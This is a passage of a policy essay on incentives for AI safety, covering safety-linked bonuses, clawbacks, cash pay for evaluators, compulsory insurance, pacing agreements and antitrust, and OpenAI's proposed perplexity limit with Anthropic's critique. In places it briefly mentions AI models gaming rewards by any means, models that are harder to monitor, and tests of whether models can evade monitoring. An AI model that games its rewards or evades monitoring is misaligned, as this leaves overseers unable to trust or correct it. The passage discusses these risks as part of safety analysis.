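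An AI company could similarly freeze a team's launches after a certain number of serious safety alerts. But outages are frequent and computers record them automatically, whereas a team might go years without a serious alert before its first catastrophe. If people had to file the alerts themselves, the threat of a freeze would also give them a reason not to.

Anthropic moved more than 100 employees from its main capabilities teams to alignment and safety work, according to La Nación's *Dario Amodei, de Anthropic, vuelve a proponer frenar el ritmo* ("Dario Amodei of Anthropic again proposes slowing the pace"). It would be useful to know whether they are promoted as quickly as colleagues who stayed on capabilities teams.

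### Bonuses for security at Microsoft and safety at Boeing

In 2023, hackers linked to China broke into Microsoft's email systems and read the messages of senior American officials. The following spring, the Cyber Safety Review Board, a US government panel, called Microsoft's security culture inadequate. Microsoft announced in May 2024 that it would tie part of its top executives' pay to security. Its president, Brad Smith, told Congress that security would determine a third of the individual-performance portion of these executives' annual bonuses. Microsoft also made security part of every employee's performance review.

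The chief executive, Satya Nadella, asked the board to reduce his bonus for that year because of the security failures, and he received $5.2 million instead of about $10.7 million. His total pay still rose by 63%, to $79.1 million, because most of it came in shares. The cut was worth about 7% of that total, so it worked better as a signal to staff than as a financial penalty.

Boeing made a larger change after a panel blew off one of its 737 MAX aircraft in flight in January 2024. It based 60% of the annual bonus in its commercial aircraft division on safety and quality, where financial results had previously determined 75%. Staff also had to complete safety training to receive any bonus.

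Neither case shows how much the bonuses achieved. In July 2025, hackers used flaws in Microsoft's SharePoint software to break into hundreds of organisations, but Microsoft had sold the software long before the new scheme, and nobody knows how many other flaws the scheme prevented. In October 2025, the Federal Aviation Administration let Boeing raise production of the 737 from 38 to 42 a month, which suggests that quality had improved, but the agency's earlier production limit or its increased inspections could also explain the improvement.

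Both companies acted after a public disaster, when customers and officials were demanding change. An AI developer that adopted such a scheme before a disaster would have to decide how much safety should count while its sales team was asking for the next model.

### Do injury bonuses prevent injuries?

Many factories and construction firms pay bonuses when recorded injuries stay low. Workers can earn these bonuses by preventing injuries, as the company wants, or by not reporting them. A worker who reports an injury may cost the whole team its bonus.

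Glenn Pransky and colleagues (1999) surveyed 98 industrial workers for *Under-Reporting of Work-Related Disorders in the Workplace*. Fewer than 5% had officially reported a work-related injury or illness in the past year, but more than 85% had experienced work-related symptoms, and 30% had lost working time or needed lighter duties. The researchers thought that safety incentives had indirectly discouraged reporting, and that fear of reprisals and a belief that pain was a normal part of the job had also contributed.

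The wider evidence against these bonuses is thinner than critics often suggest. In 2012, the US Government Accountability Office found only six studies of safety incentive programmes. Two of them examined whether the programmes affected injury reporting, and neither found an effect. But several experts told the agency that rewarding low injury rates could discourage workers from reporting injuries. A fall in recorded injuries can't settle the question, because it could mean either that fewer workers were hurt or that fewer injuries were reported.

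Even accurate injury figures can miss the worst dangers. In April 2010, an explosion on the Deepwater Horizon oil rig killed 11 people, nine of them employees of Transocean, which owned the rig. Transocean later told its shareholders that 2010 had been its best year for safety, based on the rate and potential severity of recorded incidents. It paid its executives part of their safety bonus. After a public outcry, the executives gave the money to a fund for the victims' families.

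A frontier developer could make the same mistake by rewarding a drop in harmful answers. GPT-6 Astra, for instance, triggered fewer flags than an earlier model but was harder to monitor. Rewarding staff for reporting hazards and near misses would be safer, because they would then lose money by hiding them. If staff abused this reward, they would probably do so by filing many trivial reports, which would waste time but hide fewer problems.

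### Pay that a company can take back

A company could hold back part of a launch bonus for several years and cancel it if the product causes serious harm. It could also reserve the right to reclaim money already paid, which is called a clawback.

Banks are the main precedent. In *The Wages of Failure* (2010), Lucian Bebchuk, Alma Cohen and Holger Spamann calculated that the top five executives at Bear Stearns together took out about $1.4 billion in bonuses and share sales between 2000 and 2008, and the top five at Lehman Brothers about $1 billion. The executives lost a great deal when the banks collapsed, but the years of risk-taking had already made them very rich.

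Britain introduced some of the strictest rules on bankers' pay after the 2008 financial crisis. Senior bankers had to wait at least seven years for the last of their bonus, and their bank could reclaim bonuses for up to ten years. In October 2025, regulators cut the wait to four years, partly to make Britain's financial sector more competitive. Competitive pressure can therefore weaken rules on pay, just as it can weaken an AI company's safety framework.

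There is some evidence that deferring executives' pay makes banks safer. Rosalind Bennett, Levent Güntay and Haluk Unal (2015) found that banks were less likely to default in the financial crisis if, in 2006, their chief executives held more in pensions and deferred pay relative to shares. These executives stood to lose that money if the bank failed. But cautious people may also choose cautious banks and cautious forms of pay.

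The amount at stake matters more than the delay. Suppose an engineer will receive $1 million if a launch goes well and lose it if the launch ends in disaster. However high the risk, the engineer loses nothing by launching compared with not launching, and might gain $1 million. If the engineer could also lose $3 million of pay from earlier years, the launch would stop being worthwhile at a 25% risk of disaster. Lowering that threshold to 5% would require putting $19 million at risk. Clawbacks are therefore most useful for executives who have accumulated a lot of deferred pay.

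Rules that cancel pay after an incident can also encourage silence, because someone who will lose years of pay if the incident becomes public has a strong reason to hide it. A company that can cancel pay also has power over its critics, as OpenAI's exit agreements showed. A safer rule would cancel pay for hiding an incident or ignoring a documented warning, but never for reporting one, and would leave the decision to independent directors.

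### Cash for people who judge risk

Companies could pay the people who assess models with cash instead of stock, which would remove their financial stake in a launch at a modest cost. If OpenAI had 50 such employees and paid each one $1.5 million in cash instead of stock, matching its average stock-based pay in 2025, it would need $75 million a year. That is just over 1% of what it spent on stock-based pay for all its staff.

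Some people reply that evaluators should have a stake in the company like everyone else. A warning is more convincing when the person giving it loses a lot of money by doing so. Colleagues may also listen more readily to someone they see as one of them than to an inspector on a special contract.

The reply is realistic about how organisations work, but it covers only warnings. Owning shares makes an evaluator more believable when they say a model is dangerous, but less believable when they say it is safe. Companies launch a model when evaluators say it is safe, so that judgement most needs to be credible.

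*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (2013), by Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan, tested a similar idea with pollution inspectors in India, whom factories had previously chosen and paid. The researchers randomly assigned inspectors to some factories, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund and rechecked some of their readings. These inspectors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory met the pollution standard, and the factories then polluted less. The experiment changed several things at once, so it doesn't show how much the pay mattered by itself. It suggests that cash will work better if the company being judged doesn't choose the evaluator or set the fee.

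Cash pay also wouldn't remove the financial stake of evaluators who already own shares, so they would have to sell them. And it wouldn't have changed the incentives of Altman, who has the final say on OpenAI's launches, because he had no shares.

### What executives are paid for now

Some public companies have begun to tie executives' bonuses to AI, mostly to speed up its use. The pay consultancy Pearl Meyer reviewed about 2,500 companies' filings from 2026 and found 58 that counted AI in executive pay (Haggerty, *AI in Incentive Plans*). Only about seven of the 58 (12%) used a separate AI measure. Most included AI in broader goals or in a general assessment of the executive, and most rewarded adoption, training or "transformation" rather than financial results.

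Batish and Gordon's *AI as a Performance Metric* gives examples from 2025 filings. The chipmaker Qorvo based 20% of a long-term award on exploring and deploying AI tools. Juniper Networks gave a 10% weight to winning "the AI opportunity". Ralph Lauren planned to replace its citizenship and sustainability measures with AI ones.

Some companies reward executives for managing AI's risks. Haggerty describes one that assesses an executive on setting guidelines for the use of AI as well as on using it. But companies can easily count the tools they roll out, and Haggerty warns that this measure may reward tools that nobody meaningfully uses. These companies are mostly customers of AI companies, and executives whose bonuses depend on adopting AI quickly are unlikely to press their suppliers for a slower release.

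### Liability and compulsory insurance

Changing bonuses won't help much if the company itself profits from taking risks. Liability law is meant to change that by making companies pay for the harm they cause. It works poorly for disasters that cost more than the company is worth.

Compulsory insurance could give companies more reason to reduce the risk of damage they couldn't afford to pay for. Suppose a company worth $25 billion runs a 1% risk each year of causing $1 trillion of damage, and could halve that risk for $500 million. The company can lose only the $25 billion it is worth. Halving the risk therefore reduces its expected loss by just $125 million, so the precaution isn't worth the money. Now suppose the law requires it to buy $200 billion of cover. If the premium matched the expected payout, it would be $2 billion a year, and halving the risk would cut it by $1 billion, which is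 more than the precaution costs.

Insurance gives an AI company a new reason to be careful only if the insurer notices the company's precautions and charges less for them. If the premium is the same either way, the company may even take less care, because someone else will pay for part of the damage. Economists call this problem moral hazard.

*When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) collects cases where insurers made an industry safer and cases where they failed. Insurers have inspected companies, enforced safety codes and paid for research. They have also charged too little to win business, and encouraged companies to meet safety requirements only on paper or hide information. Trout, who works for an AI insurance company, concludes that insurance helps most with catastrophic accidents that harm people other than the company's customers, because customers already press companies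 to fix faults in their products.

Trout therefore recommends a legal requirement to insure against catastrophic risks only. It would encourage the major developers to form one specialised insurer, ideally a mutual owned by its customers, and bar any developer from insuring itself through a subsidiary. In a mutual, each developer would help pay for the others' disasters, so Anthropic would have a financial reason to care how OpenAI contains its test agents.

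The amount of cover needed is a serious obstacle. The shared insurance scheme for American nuclear power stations covers about $16 billion per accident, far less than the cover in the example. Insurers would also have to price risks for which they have almost no past claims. Insurance would be little use as compensation after a disaster that killed most of humanity, because few people would be left to claim, but it could still encourage precautions that also reduce that risk.

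### Who pays for a safer model?

Frontier developers sell access to their models to businesses that deal with the public. If a travel agency's chatbot gave a customer bad legal advice about cancelling a booking, for example, it could damage the agency's reputation. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) models how much the developer and the business each spend on preventing such accidents.

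In the model, one provider decides how much safety training to do, then bargains with each business over the price of access. The businesses can add their own safety training before they compete for customers. Accidents cost only the businesses money, so the provider gains from a safer AI model only if it can charge more for it.

The provider may therefore invest too little, because it pays the full cost of its safety training but captures only part of the gain from the deal. If the businesses pay a subscription and still do some safety training themselves, the provider's investment in Tsoy's formulas is proportional to φ^(1/(1−ρ)), where φ is the provider's bargaining power and ρ describes how well its safety training carries over to the businesses' tasks. If both are 0.5, the provider invests only about a quarter of the amount that would maximise the whole industry's profit. The businesses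 would gain if they jointly paid it to do more, but each one bargains separately.

Competition between the businesses, by contrast, generally makes them invest more in safety than would maximise the industry's profit, because a business with fewer accidents can take customers from its rivals. So the model doesn't support a general claim that competition is bad for safety.

Tsoy finds that a minimum safety standard never reduces total investment in safety, though a very strict one might drive the provider out of the market. Larger fines for accidents raise investment but reduce profits and may slow the adoption of AI. Subsidies raise both investment and profits, at the public's expense.

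The model assumes perfect enforcement and covers only ordinary errors. The provider probably has less incentive to prevent catastrophes, since customers have less reason to pay for that.

### Agreeing to slow down

An agreement between rivals would reduce the cost of caution for each of them. Suppose a one-month pause costs a company $3 billion in lost business if its rival continues, but $1 billion if both pause, and the company values the extra safety at $2 billion. It will refuse to pause alone but agree to a joint pause, even though it values safety the same in both cases.

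On 12 September, Amodei (2026) used *We Must Pace the Frontier* to call for companies in democratic countries to agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, and for governments to seek an agreement with authoritarian states. He also offered outside evaluators access to Anthropic. He argued that an extra year or two of research before models reach critical capabilities could greatly reduce the risk, but he did not propose to stop training models.

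Altman, Musk and Demis Hassabis, who leads Google DeepMind, publicly agreed the same day. Altman also said it would be "ill-advised" for OpenAI to list its shares now, according to Randall (2026), in *Anthropic, OpenAI IPO paths diverge as firms sound alarm bells for civilization*. A delayed listing removes one reason to hurry, though OpenAI still has to raise money.

On 18 September, four people who pay for AI subscriptions sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Musk's AI company. The Korea Times' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026) reports that they accuse the companies of illegally agreeing to give customers slower progress than competition would have produced. The plaintiffs don't object to a company slowing down on its own.

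American competition law could make it illegal for AI companies to agree to slow down together. The Sherman Act forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade, and courts treat a bare agreement between rivals to limit output as illegal whatever its purpose. If the restriction is part of a legitimate joint project, a court will instead weigh its benefits against its harms. Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements* advises that a promise to "collectively slow capability development" would look much worse in court than joint safety research after which each company sets its own schedule. However, companies that set their own schedules would still have a reason to rush.

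Specialists disagree about how a court would decide. Clubic's *Les géants de l'IA veulent ralentir* ("The AI giants want to slow down") quotes David Lawrence, a former policy director in the Justice Department's antitrust division, who argues that agreements to prevent a catastrophe increase output and help competition. The article also cites the European Commission's fine of about $1 billion on carmakers that agreed not to clean emissions beyond the legal minimum. That case shows that competition law can also protect safety by punishing companies that agree to do less for the public.

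AI companies asked Congress and regulators for a broad exemption from antitrust law. The Trump administration dismissed the request as "moat-digging", or an attempt to keep out competitors (Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*). Altman said the companies didn't need to wait for an exemption to start work on safety (Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI, and Google face antitrust lawsuit*).

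The White House accord that followed on 29 September covers controls and audits, not speed. It creates no new legal requirements, although the signatories agreed to meet regularly to set safety standards (Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). On 3 December, they agreed to form an internal safety team and hire an external auditor by the end of the year, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*. They also aim for an independent board committee to review their compliance by 31 January 2027.

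Critics also doubt the companies' motives. Karpf (2026) points out in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that Anthropic was winning the race when its chief executive asked everyone to slow down, and argues against letting the industry regulate itself. Anthropic had agreed to buy $517 billion of computing capacity in the 11 months to August. According to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), METR found in November that the company was developing AI about twice as fast as a year earlier.

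A company that wants everyone to slow down may still race until the others do, so these facts don't prove that Amodei was insincere. But they show why outsiders would want an agreement they can check. Checking would require the kind of access that Anthropic gave METR for its study, when it let METR see internal data and interview staff.

By 30 November, Amodei was asking for legislation. His proposals included independent safety tests, with the government able to block unsafe models, and a possible wait of 60 to 90 days before a company could use a powerful new model to develop its successor (Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown*). La Nación reports that Anthropic has already adopted a 14-day wait as an experiment.

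A fixed wait matters more as research speeds up. In the earlier example of accelerating AI research, a three-month wait would lengthen the cycles from 6, 4.8, 3.8 and 3.1 months to 9, 7.8, 6.8 and 6.1 months. The wait would take up a third of the first cycle and almost half of the fourth. The effect would be smaller if researchers kept making progress with the older model during the wait.

Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders want to go further and have proposed a permanent ban on AI too powerful for people to control. Amodei thinks a complete halt is neither feasible nor desirable, partly because authoritarian states might then build the technology first.

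### A limit based on predicting text

Any agreement on speed needs a way to measure it. On the same day as Amodei's second essay, Altman and Brockman proposed limits on how far AI can exceed human ability. The limits would rise as safeguards improved, and developers would have to show that their safeguards were good enough before crossing each threshold. OpenAI wants the first threshold to depend mainly on whether people can still monitor the models. It argues that shared limits would keep cautious companies from falling behind.

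The proposed measure is perplexity, which is lower the better a model predicts the next piece of a text, called a token. Suppose a model gives probabilities of 1/2 and 1/8 to the two tokens that actually come next. Their geometric mean is 1/4, and the perplexity is its inverse, 4, the same as for random guessing among four equally likely options.

Pachocki argues in OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence* that new abilities tend to appear as perplexity falls. On OpenAI's main test text, the logarithm of perplexity was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and 0.91 for GPT-4. It is now below 0.8, and the latest models have powerful new skills in mathematics and hacking. A limit on perplexity would apply before anyone knew which dangerous skills a model would have, and regardless of how much of the research AI had done.

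Jared Kaplan of Anthropic replied on 4 December. He welcomed OpenAI's openness but argued that the measure misses much of what makes a model capable, because perplexity describes only the base model, not the skills that reinforcement learning adds. The table shows the figures Kaplan gave for OpenAI's models, as reported in IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI"AI 限速"倡议* ("Anthropic responds to OpenAI's 'AI speed limit' initiative"). The capability scores combine many tests.

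| Model | Logarithm of perplexity | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

A limit of 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, which was the more capable model.

Kaplan also warned that developers could easily game the measure. A company close to the limit could stop improving its base model and spend its computing power on reinforcement learning instead. That might be worse for safety, because faulty rewards can teach a model to maximize its score by any means, a problem OpenAI has already had. The limit would then have the same flaw as an injury bonus, because a company could meet it while dangers it doesn't measure grew.

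OpenAI had anticipated part of this criticism. It proposed using perplexity alongside other evaluations, and Mint's *What is perplexity metric* reports that Pachocki listed the measure's failure to count later training as one of its weaknesses. Companies also use different test texts, so their figures aren't directly comparable. A common test text would help, but a developer might then train its model to do slightly worse on that text without making it less capable.

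Kaplan would combine several checks: tests of the finished model's abilities, tests of whether it can evade monitoring, measures of how much AI is speeding up research, outside auditors working inside the company, and a waiting period before staff use a new model to build the next one. A company would find it harder to game all of these at once, but rivals would also have more trouble agreeing on them and on what to do when the results conflict. Pachocki has not yet proposed a first limit or a date for one, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits*.
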